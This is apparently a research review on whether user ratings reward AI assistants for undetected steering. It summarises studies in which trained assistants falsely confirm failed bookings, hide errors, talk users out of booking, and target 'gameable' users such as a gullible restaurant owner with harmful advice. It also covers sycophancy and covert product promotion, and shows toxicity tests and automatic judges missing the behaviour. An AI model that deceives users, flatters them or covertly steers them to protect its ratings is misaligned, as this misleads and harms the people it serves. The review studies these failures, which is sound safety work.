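During training, the assistant learned three ways to avoid admitting that a booking had failed. The simplest was to lie, as when it told a couple planning an anniversary dinner that they had a table for 7:30 on Friday even though the reservation system was down. The second was to carry on as if nothing had happened, for example by asking for more details. The third was to raise doubts about whether the user should book at all.

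None of these users can know about the failure when they rate the response, so the detection rate is close to zero. The false confirmation is a clear case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because it makes the result look better than it was. The couple will discover the failure when they arrive at the restaurant, but a user who decides not to book may never learn of it.

This third method can be mild. In one example, a user wants a weekend pass to a film festival but wonders whether reading subtitles for several films will be tiring. When the ticket tool fails, one trained version of the assistant agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film before committing to a whole weekend. Each sentence is reasonable and the doubt was the user's own, but this is steering because the assistant learned to give this advice to protect its rating after an error,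 whether or not the festival suited the user.

The average rating rose by more than five points out of ten, so g was large in this simulation, partly because of the prompts. The rating model's instructions stated that the user "doesn't like errors", and the assistant's instructions stated that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them. A real customer might give a decent rating to an assistant that admits the system is down and offers to try again. The experiment shows that training will produce an assistant that hides bad news when honesty lowers its ratings enough, but it can't show how much honesty lowers ratings from real users.

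The laptop case also differs because an honest recommendation may please the buyer just as much as a steered one, whereas an honest booking assistant has to disappoint the user. The booking result therefore supports the claim that ratings reward steering when the truth is unwelcome, but not the claim that they reward a hidden preference for one of two equally attractive laptops.

In a variation, Williams and colleagues let the model write private notes before replying. The trained model stopped inventing booking details but still left out the error. For a trip to Bali, its notes contained a plan to praise the beaches and jungles, and the conclusion that "Mentioning the error is not helpful." A user would find this omission harder to catch than a false confirmation.

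The behaviour also spread between settings. The model trained only on action advice scored 7.68 in the booking setting, compared with 2.91 for the original model, because it had started lying about bookings. A model trained on ratings from one product could therefore mislead users of another product where the company never used ratings.

### Aiming at the users who will reward it

In the experiments described so far, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. For therapy talk, Williams and colleagues also trained on a mixed population in which only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged a harmful wish. The other 98% preferred to be told not to act on it. The assistant could read notes describing each gameable user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and each of the others as independent.

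The assistant learned to tell gullible users from independent ones. The researchers tested it on two versions of a restaurant owner named Mateo, who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. Both versions had the same life history and sent the same message, but one was independent and the other gullible. The assistant gave the independent Mateo sensible help with the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff were incompetent and that he should yell at them more.

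The assistant could learn to target gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable and the only clue was whether a user liked red or blue, it learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the opening messages gave little or no clue, it guessed from the user's next message, then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

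These users noticed the encouragement and liked it, so the 2% result is about sycophancy, but the targeting is also relevant to undetected steering. The break-even detection rate in the previous section treated all users alike, whereas an assistant that can guess who will notice can choose whom to steer. In the earlier example, unnoticed steering raises a rating by 0.1 points, noticed steering lowers it by 1.2, and the break-even rate is 7.7%. Suppose half the buyers are experts who notice 39% of the time, and half are novices who notice 1% of the time. The average detection rate is 20%, so steering everyone lowers the mean rating. Steering only the novices raises their mean rating by about 0.09 points, so training would favour it.

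Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are less exposed to this, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual annotator. Users reveal a lot about themselves, especially to an assistant that remembers past conversations.

### What safety data and automatic judges changed

The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety data, consisting of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

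The therapy model trained with safety data scored 0.04 on a common toxicity test, where lower is better, compared with 0.12 for the original model, yet it still encouraged harmful wishes. A company relying on the test would have thought the model had become safer. The booking model's scores on the toxicity test and two sycophancy tests matched the original model's to two decimal places. None of these tests involved a failed booking, so they could not detect the model hiding one.

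The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a short instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The judge often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In therapy conversations, it removed much of the worst material, but the assistant still learned to encourage users because borderline conversations remained in the training data.

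In the booking setting, the judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking, which is the shift to subtler steering described in the previous section. The festival reply about subtitles came from a model trained with this filter.

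A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini would probably catch more steering. But nothing in the festival reply is false, and a careful friend might give the same advice. A developer could identify it as steering only by running the same conversation with a working booking tool and checking whether the assistant still recommends caution.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the models tested are much weaker than the assistants that companies offer in 2026. A stronger model could find subtler ways to please a rater, or it could retain its safety training better, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse.

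The biggest weakness of these experiments is that they did not involve real users. Williams and colleagues relied partly on the human study by Wen and colleagues to make up for this, but that study is weaker evidence now that an attempt to replicate it has failed.

### Rating advice before and after the purchase

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in conference proceedings in 2026) tested shopping advice on real people, although it too used simulated people for training. The paper's explanation for bad advice is that an immediate rating depends partly on a prediction. A buyer who rates a shopping assistant before the television arrives is rating how good they expect the television to be, and the assistant has just shaped that expectation. Exaggerating the good points and hiding the bad ones therefore raises the rating.

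In their online shop, a customer chooses among three products or buys nothing. Each product has a price and eight features, such as screen resolution or battery life. The assistant sees the full list, while the customer has to ask. The customer has one absolute requirement, like 8K resolution on a television, and in some versions also wants the lowest price. The researchers built similar settings for choosing restaurants and online courses.

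They define true utility from the product list alone, without using the customer's rating:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid, if the product meets it

If our laptop buyer paid $850 when a $700 rival would have done the same work, true utility would be 700/850, or about 0.82. Compared with the best choice, overpaying lowers it by 0.18, whereas buying a product that lacks the required feature lowers it by 2. The measure captures hidden overcharging, but large changes in its average mostly reflect whether customers got the feature they needed.

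The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. For each setting, the customer model compared about 11,000 pairs of conversations and chose the more satisfying one from each pair. Training Llama-2-7B on these immediate preferences raised simulated satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered true utility to −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction also rose and utility fell for restaurants and courses.

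The training method also mattered. Utility fell to −0.71 with a method that keeps generating new answers and scoring them with a reward model, but only to −0.51 with a simpler method that learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. This is consistent with the worry that optimising harder for a flawed signal does more damage.

### The study of 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. One was trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback, which the simulated customer gives after learning whether the product met its requirement. The participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the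 product. The regret rate is how often participants regretted their decision.

| Measure | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Correlation of immediate rating with true utility | Not significant (p = 0.47) | Significant (p = 0.0005) |

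A company looking only at the first row would see no reason to prefer the second model, although its customers did far better. The two models' ratings diverged once buyers learned what they had bought. Immediate ratings tracked true utility only for the second model, so they were useful evidence when the assistant was mostly truthful and little or no use when it wasn't.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail to penalise misleading advice, but the estimate is imprecise. With about 100 people per model and the reported spread of ratings, a 95% confidence interval for the first model's advantage runs from about −0.23 to +0.33 points. The result is therefore consistent with a penalty of 0.2 points, which training could detect.

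The 0.05-point advantage is well within the noise, so the study doesn't show that real people reward misleading advice. The evidence for a reward comes from training, where simulated customers preferred the conversations that taught the assistant to make false claims. Liang and colleagues checked these simulated customers against real people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. The simulated customers agreed with the majority about which assistant was better in all ten, and their purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%. A majority vote also hides the few people who may have noticed something wrong, and their low ratings are the ones that would penalise steering.

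The misleading advice was also blatant. If an assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the buyer can discover the error by switching it on.

### How hindsight training works

Hindsight training changes what the rater knows before giving a verdict. It has four steps:

1. The assistant advises a simulated customer.
2. The customer makes a decision.
3. A language model serving as a "world model" simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
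4. The rater sees this outcome and then says which of two assistants gave better service.

The simulated outcome must not depend on what the assistant claimed, which researchers can ensure by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If the assistant praises a resolution that the television doesn't have, the praise may affect the purchase but not the simulated outcome. The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. Llama-2-7B still ended with a positive true utility of 0.12 when the assistant's own small base model simulated the outcomes, compared with 0.18 when the larger model did.

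A theorem in the paper supports waiting longer before asking for a rating. If the rater sees N steps of consequences and later steps count for less by a factor γ each time, the consequences still to come can distort a comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ),

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The theorem doesn't cover a cheaper product that the buyer never hears about.

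Liang and colleagues show this failure in one of their examples. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, at $950 and $770. Option C is listed at $584 with no information about its racks. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claims that A and C have adjustable racks, and the customer buys C. The hindsight-trained assistant says that only A has them, so the customer pays $950.

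The racks on A do adjust, and once the customer learns this, the assistant's advice looks correct and the $180 overpayment stays hidden. True utility is 770/950, or 0.81, almost the same as for the laptop buyer. Hindsight feedback exposes a product that fails the requirement, but it can't show that the assistant steered the customer among products that all seem satisfactory.

The simulated raters even had an advantage over real users, because they compared two conversations about the same three products. They could notice if one assistant mentioned the $770 dishwasher and the other didn't, while a user who clicks thumbs-up after a purchase sees only one conversation.

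Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which shows the rater all the outcome information. This brought satisfaction and true utility closer together. A rater who could see the other products' features and prices could tell that B was cheaper. Outside a simulation, a company would have to collect that information itself.

Hindsight ratings work even less well for people who decide not to buy. In the study of 200 people, they learned nothing new before their second rating because they had no product to check. Similarly, if the user who skipped the film festival gave a hindsight rating a month later, they would still believe that the subtitles were the problem and would not know that the ticket search had failed.

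## How people rate assistants that flatter and agree with them

The training experiments used simulated users, whose tastes the researchers had partly written into the prompts. Other researchers have measured what real people reward, mostly by asking them to rate sycophantic assistants. An assistant that takes a user's side in a quarrel can change how the user sees it, and the user may mistake the agreement for an outside opinion. When that happens, the user is rating an assistant that has influenced them without their noticing.

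### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first checked how often 11 language models side with people who are in the wrong. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had found the poster at fault in every case, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

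They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants read one of four such posts, imagined being its author, and read a sycophantic or critical reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that the sycophantic replies were GPT-4o's own answers in cases where it had sided with the post's author. For the critical replies, they had GPT-4o rewrite its answer to reach the opposite verdict, using human commenters' arguments but keeping its usual style.

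In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
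|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher for quality in the first experiment and the live chat, and about 15% higher in the second experiment. Their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher in the first experiment and the live chat. The responses also influenced participants' letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

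Participants seem to have been rewarding mainly the verdict, not friendlier wording. The first experiment also varied the tone, and making the same reply warm and chatty had no significant effect on its rated quality or on participants' likelihood of returning.

The live-chat gain of 0.46 points is about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, three times the gain assumed in the earlier example. This average includes any participants who noticed the bias and rated the model lower for it, so the gain among those who didn't notice should be at least as large. If users who notice still lower their ratings by 1.2 points, the break-even detection rate rises from 7.7% to about 20%.

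### Approval compared with honest advice

In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed the sycophantic model to approve of the user and the critical model to find fault, whatever had happened. They had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore show that people prefer unconditional approval to unconditional disapproval, but not how either would compare with an assistant that judged each case on its merits.

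Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested something closer to that. They used a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, in four versions:

- **Objective.** Its instructions were to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave new evidence or a good reason.
- **Default.** It had no extra instructions.
- **Soft sycophantic.** It looked for reasons why the user might be right and disagreed very gently.
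- **Hard sycophantic.** It put agreement ahead of accuracy and gave way when the user pushed back.

Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the assistant and rated it on five-point scales. Separately, the researchers tested each version on factual questions where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The table's last two columns compare each version with the default, after the researchers' statistical adjustments.

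| Version | Accuracy after repeated pushback | Satisfaction | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| Default | 59.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Soft sycophantic | 44.7% | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Hard sycophantic | 8.7% | −0.12 | +0.03 |

Only the objective version's ratings differ significantly from the default's. A company choosing among these versions by user satisfaction would discard the most accurate one. It would also have little reason to prefer the default over a version that abandons nearly every correct answer under pressure.

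The ratings stopped rising once the model was as agreeable as the default, which already sided with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on three standard tests. Ratings would therefore push a blunt model towards agreement, but in this experiment an already agreeable model did not get higher ratings by agreeing more.

Participants were not rewarding errors they could see, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the factual test did not involve them. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants were reacting to the objective version's disagreement or to how it disagreed. People may simply dislike feeling less sure of their opinions. Participants' confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default, although all four versions changed people's opinions about equally often.

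### What preference data rewards

In 2023, researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early training data and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers. The researchers also tested how the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored responses to common misconceptions. It almost always scored a convincing endorsement of the user's mistake above a correction without an explanation. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher nearly half the time.

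However, agreement is often right, and a preference for it is worrying only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong in three large sets of human preferences. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In the researchers' check, its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

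Overall, people had a modest preference for agreement. The two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest when the user's view had some merit.

The averages hide a difference between datasets that matters for satisfaction feedback. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put their own questions to two models on a website and vote for the better answer, which is close to what a user does when clicking thumbs-up. The other datasets come from recruited workers. HH-RLHF asked them to imagine being the user, and Community Alignment asked people in five countries to compare answers in a study of diverse values. The margin below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

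| Dataset | Margin over all claims | Margin when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In Chatbot Arena, the margin also rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes cases to 16.3 points in high-stakes ones. The people most like ordinary users thus rewarded agreement more in some of the cases where they most needed correction. Recruited annotators showed this tendency much less or not at all, which supports giving weight to their judgements as well as to users' ratings. The comparison is imperfect because the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models and may differ in many other ways.

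Even a modest preference for agreement can change a model, because training amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues biased preference data in several ways and measured how strongly the resulting reward favoured agreement. This measure predicted whether training would make a model more or less sycophantic.

Sycophancy also has causes other than users' ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automatic judge that scored answers for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with a judge instructed to give those values less weight. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points without any further training. Sycophancy in a deployed assistant therefore doesn't prove that satisfaction feedback caused it.

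### Whether users know what they are rewarding

People may know when an assistant is flattering them or simply agreeing with them. Someone who complains to a chatbot about a colleague may want sympathy instead of a verdict, and a high rating then means that the chatbot gave them what they wanted. If so, sycophancy has little to do with undetected steering.

Cheng and colleagues found that about 7% of participants who had used a sycophantic model described it as objective or unbiased in their written reflections, compared with 8% of those who had used a critical one. The difference was not significant. Some users of the sycophantic model, which had instructions to approve of them, praised its "honest assessment". If users knowingly chose sympathy over judgement, we would expect them to call this model kind or supportive, and seldom impartial. The reflections are only weak evidence against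 that explanation, because more than nine in ten participants in each group did not mention objectivity and may have held any view of it.

In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*) found that participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged their views. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

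*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments whose design helps separate what pleased people from what influenced them. The first experiment was about gun control, and the second was about abortion, immigration and healthcare. In the third, some chatbots presented facts for or against the participant's view, while others validated or disagreed without giving facts. One-sided facts were the main cause of the change in attitudes, whereas validation was the main cause of enjoyment.

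The objection is partly right, because people probably do notice validation and want it. But they seem not to notice that the assistant also selects which facts to present with it, and those facts account for most of the persuasion.

It is hard to notice when an assistant selects facts that support a user's view, because each fact can be true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. A sycophantic chatbot gave some of them examples that fitted their current guess. Another group saw random sequences that obeyed the true rule, including some that contradicted their guesses, and found the rule more often. People who used a GPT model without special instructions found the rule about as rarely as those who used a deliberately sycophantic one. Over three rounds, the confidence of people using the model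 without special instructions rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured both ratings and awareness. They asked 24 students with little machine learning experience to repair two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but one endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students did worse with the sycophantic chatbot and spent more time following unhelpful advice, yet their ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly.

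Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the students could describe any difference between the chatbots, without hinting that there was one. Seven mentioned something related to sycophancy, five mentioned only other things such as formatting or tone, and twelve had noticed nothing. The detection rate was therefore 29% (95% confidence interval about 13% to 51%). The rate for ordinary users could well be lower, since they don't normally compare two versions.

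The study is consistent with the claim that people don't lower their ratings for influence they haven't noticed, but 24 people are too few to establish it, and a substantial drop in ratings could have gone undetected. The students did rate the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas, for how much they felt they had improved, and for how engaged they had been. Questions about these things may detect a difference that a general question about helpfulness misses.

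Knowing about sycophancy in general did not help students much in recognizing it. Twelve students said that chatbots they used in daily life would contradict themselves to agree with the user, but eight of them failed to identify the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. One of the eight, who said they would "rather have the chatbot be rude", noticed doing worse with the sycophantic chatbot but blamed their own uninformed questions. Users who blame themselves have no reason to give the assistant a lower rating.

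General distrust of AI doesn't solve the problem either. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants rated the reply lower for quality and trust when told it came from an AI, but its sycophancy influenced them just as much.

### Influence that flatters and influence that serves a third party

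In the experiments on quarrels and politics, the sycophantic assistant pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. People like this, which helps explain why the ratings went up. A retailer or political sponsor, by contrast, has a fixed goal, which may not match what the user already thinks.

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant to sell brand A laptops. A buyer who already likes brand A will hear agreement and may rate the assistant higher for it. A buyer who likes brand B will hear disagreement and may rate it lower, even if they never suspect a hidden instruction. Honest advice against brand B would lower the rating about as much, so a low rating doesn't show whether the assistant steered the buyer or usefully corrected them. A buyer with no preference won't feel agreed with or contradicted.

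In an invented example, 30% of buyers lean towards brand A, 30% towards brand B and 40% towards neither. Agreeing with a buyer's leaning raises the rating by 0.3 points compared with a neutral answer, and contradicting it lowers the rating by 0.3. Recommending A to everyone leaves the average unchanged, because the gains and losses cancel. If the assistant can guess which way buyers lean, and gives those who prefer B a neutral answer while recommending A to everyone else, the average rises by 0.09 points. Training on ratings would therefore favour the selective version, although most of the buyers it steers towards A had no preference.

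The studies of sycophancy support the stronger claim that ratings can reward an influence users don't recognise, but only where the influence flatters them. They can't show that ratings reward an assistant's hidden preference for one brand when buyers don't care about brands.

A third party can change people's minds through an assistant without flattering them. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters put the candidates in order of preference. The researchers separately varied whether the information in an AI search favoured or opposed the system and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about the system.

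Rathje and colleagues separated selected facts from validation and found that people mainly enjoyed the validation. A sponsor needs the selected facts to change a user's mind, so we can't assume that covert promotion would raise ratings as sycophancy did.

An assistant could still combine flattery with steering, for example by praising a laptop buyer's eye for screen quality and then mentioning only the facts that favour brand A. The compliment could raise the buyer's rating of the assistant, while leaving out the other facts steers the buyer towards brand A.

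## How people rate assistants that secretly promote a product or a view

Several experiments have had an assistant secretly promote a product or opinion, so they resemble the laptop case more closely than experiments on flattery do.

### Choosing a book from a biased assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran the most detailed of these experiments. Each of 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers' software had randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so these suited readers no better than the others on average. Without any promotion, people would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

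Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search.** An ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top of the results.
- **Neutral chat.** An assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasive chat.** The assistant wrote its own description of each book. Its instructions were to push the sponsored one strongly and never admit to doing so.
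- **Labelled persuasion.** The assistant had the same goal, but participants received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label next to the promoted books.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The assistant had to promote the sponsored book so subtly that participants would not notice any bias.

Each chat ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. The models did not differ significantly in how often they sold a sponsored book.

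Participants rated the experience before being asked whether they had noticed any bias, so the question could not affect their ratings. Those who said yes marked the books that the assistant or search page seemed to favour. Detection accuracy is the share of marked books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
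|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Compared with neutral chat, open persuasion changed about 34 choices in 100 but raised reports of bias by only 12 in 100. Concealed persuasion changed 14 choices in 100 and raised reports of bias by 4. The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points compared with unlabelled persuasion, but the difference was not significant. Six in ten participants who saw the labels still said they noticed no bias. Some may have regarded labelled advertising as normal. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the assistant's arguments.

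The assistants praised the sponsored book and described the other four less favorably. In persuasive chat, they attached caveats or warnings to other books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them a flat, minimal description 42 points more often. These two practices predicted whether someone chose a sponsored book better than any form of praise did, but this is a correlation, because the experiment did not control when the models used them. Provably false claims were rare. A reader who sees four lukewarm descriptions and one exciting one can't easily tell whether the difference comes from the books or the assistant.

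### How many people really noticed

Under concealment, 14.6% of people reported bias, but probably fewer detected the persuasion. Carroll and colleagues warned that asking about a specific influence makes people more likely to say yes, and 10.7% reported bias in the neutral chat, where the only promotion was the order of the books. The difference between the two rates is not significant. If about 11% of people would report bias in any assistant, only around 4% detected the concealed persuasion and around 13% detected the open persuasion.

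Even these figures may overstate how often steered users notice the bias, because they cover all participants, including those who ignored the promotion. A participant who spots the bias may well pick a different book, so noticing could be rarer among those who took the sponsored one.

In an earlier experiment, far more people noticed the steering. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had participants discuss two products with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 and then make a hypothetical purchase. The researchers instructed the assistant to promote one product subtly and without lying, and varied which one. About 61% of participants noticed the attempt. Around 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product. The effect was weaker among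 people who noticed, but still significant.

A preference for one product is easier to notice when only two are on offer than across several sets of five books. GPT-4 was also weaker than the models in the book experiment. No single detection rate fits the break-even condition, because detection depends on the product range, the assistant's skill and the wording of the question.

Werner and colleagues also found that participants rated the promoted product as 19% more attractive. These ratings were of the product rather than the assistant, but if people judge an assistant partly by how much they like what it found for them, steering could raise the assistant's ratings by making the product look better.

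### Satisfaction with the biased assistants

Participants in the book experiment rated their overall experience from 1 to 5. A second score averaged their agreement with several statements, mostly about the interface, such as that it was easy to use and that they felt in control.

| Version | Overall experience | Satisfaction score | Confidence that the book was a good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
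| Neutral chat | 4.16 | 4.19 | 3.84 |
| Persuasive chat | 4.16 | 4.16 | 3.79 |
| Labelled persuasion | 4.03 | 4.11 | 3.78 |
| Concealed persuasion | 4.08 | 4.11 | 3.76 |

All four chat versions scored significantly higher than search for overall experience. The neutral chat beat search by as much as the others did, so this result doesn't show that people reward persuasion. People seem to have liked chatting about books.

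In another shopping experiment, *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) compared ordinary online search with ChatGPT, Gemini and a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products. In an article for ProMarket, Zac and Gal explain that 265 participants each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep what they didn't spend. People who used the chatbots spent more, and those with the customised version spent over a euro more on average, without getting products that had better Amazon reviews. Zac and Gal report that users did not detect the manipulation or penalise the chatbot for it. However, chatbot users reported less trust than search users did and said the task was more difficult.

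So chat can score above or below search depending on the shop, and we learn little about steering from either result. The useful comparison in the clothing study would be between the customised and the ordinary ChatGPT, but with about 66 people per group, the study could detect only a large difference in ratings. It also found steering that nobody had requested, since even the ordinary chatbots drew shoppers' attention to established and often more expensive brands, whereas Amazon's own search tends to favour best sellers.

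For the books, the cleanest comparison is between persuasive and neutral chat, because Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned people to these two versions in the same week. Persuasive chat scored 0.004 points higher on overall experience (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.13) and 0.03 points lower on satisfaction (−0.14 to +0.08). The instruction to persuade moved a third of all choices to randomly selected books but had no visible effect on ratings. A company comparing these two assistants with a few hundred surveys would have no reason to reject the biased one.

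This is the best support so far for the weaker claim that satisfaction feedback fails to penalise undetected steering. It does not prove that the penalty is zero, because the interval includes a drop of a tenth of a point, which a company with tens of thousands of ratings could detect and train on.

The comparison is also flawed because the two assistants differed in more than bias. The persuasive assistant wrote a fresh description of every book and often linked the sponsored one to the reader's tastes, while the neutral assistant only displayed the catalogue text. Readers may have enjoyed the personal attention. If this raised ratings by 0.1 points and the bias lowered them by 0.1, the two effects would cancel out and produce the same averages. To separate them, researchers would need a third assistant that writes equally lively descriptions of all five books.

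The results for concealed persuasion are less certain because Salvi and colleagues recruited that group a few weeks later. The group rated its overall experience 0.08 points lower than the neutral group did, with an interval from −0.21 to +0.05. Its point estimate was also slightly lower than that for open persuasion, although we might expect hiding the bias to raise ratings if people penalize bias they notice. Perhaps too few people in either group noticed the bias to affect the ratings, or perhaps the more restrained descriptions were less fun to read.

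### Advertisements hidden in answers

Promotion left ratings roughly unchanged in the book experiment but raised them in an experiment with hidden advertisements. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guesses a user's interests and personality from the conversation, picks a product related to the topic, and works it into the answer. Someone who asks for general travel ideas might receive a detailed itinerary for a destination that paid to be advertised. The researchers randomly assigned 179 people to a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or labelled advertisements.

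Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and more helpful than answers without advertisements. When the advertisements were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Even with labels, 49% did not notice any advertisements. People often noticed that a product was mentioned but didn't think of it as advertising. Once they learned about the practice, they described it as manipulative and deceptive.

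The stronger claim predicts this pattern, in which promotion raises ratings while it is hidden and lowers them once users know about it. The advertisements made the underlying model about 2% worse on certain standard tests, so better answers probably don't explain the higher ratings. But the instructions to advertise may have changed the style of the answers. Naming a specific product makes advice more concrete, and people may like concrete advice whether or not someone has paid for the mention.

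The advertising experiment had only about 60 people per group, and it measured how they saw the chatbot, not whether they bought the products. It shows that hidden advertising can please users, but it can't show that users who were successfully steered were more pleased. The book experiment had about 400 people per group and measured their choices, so its finding of no difference deserves more weight. Ratings could still rise in some settings and stay the same in others.

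### Whether training would reward this steering

With 14.6% of users noticing, as under concealed persuasion, the break-even condition means that ratings reward steering when

l / g < 0.854 / 0.146 ≈ 5.8.

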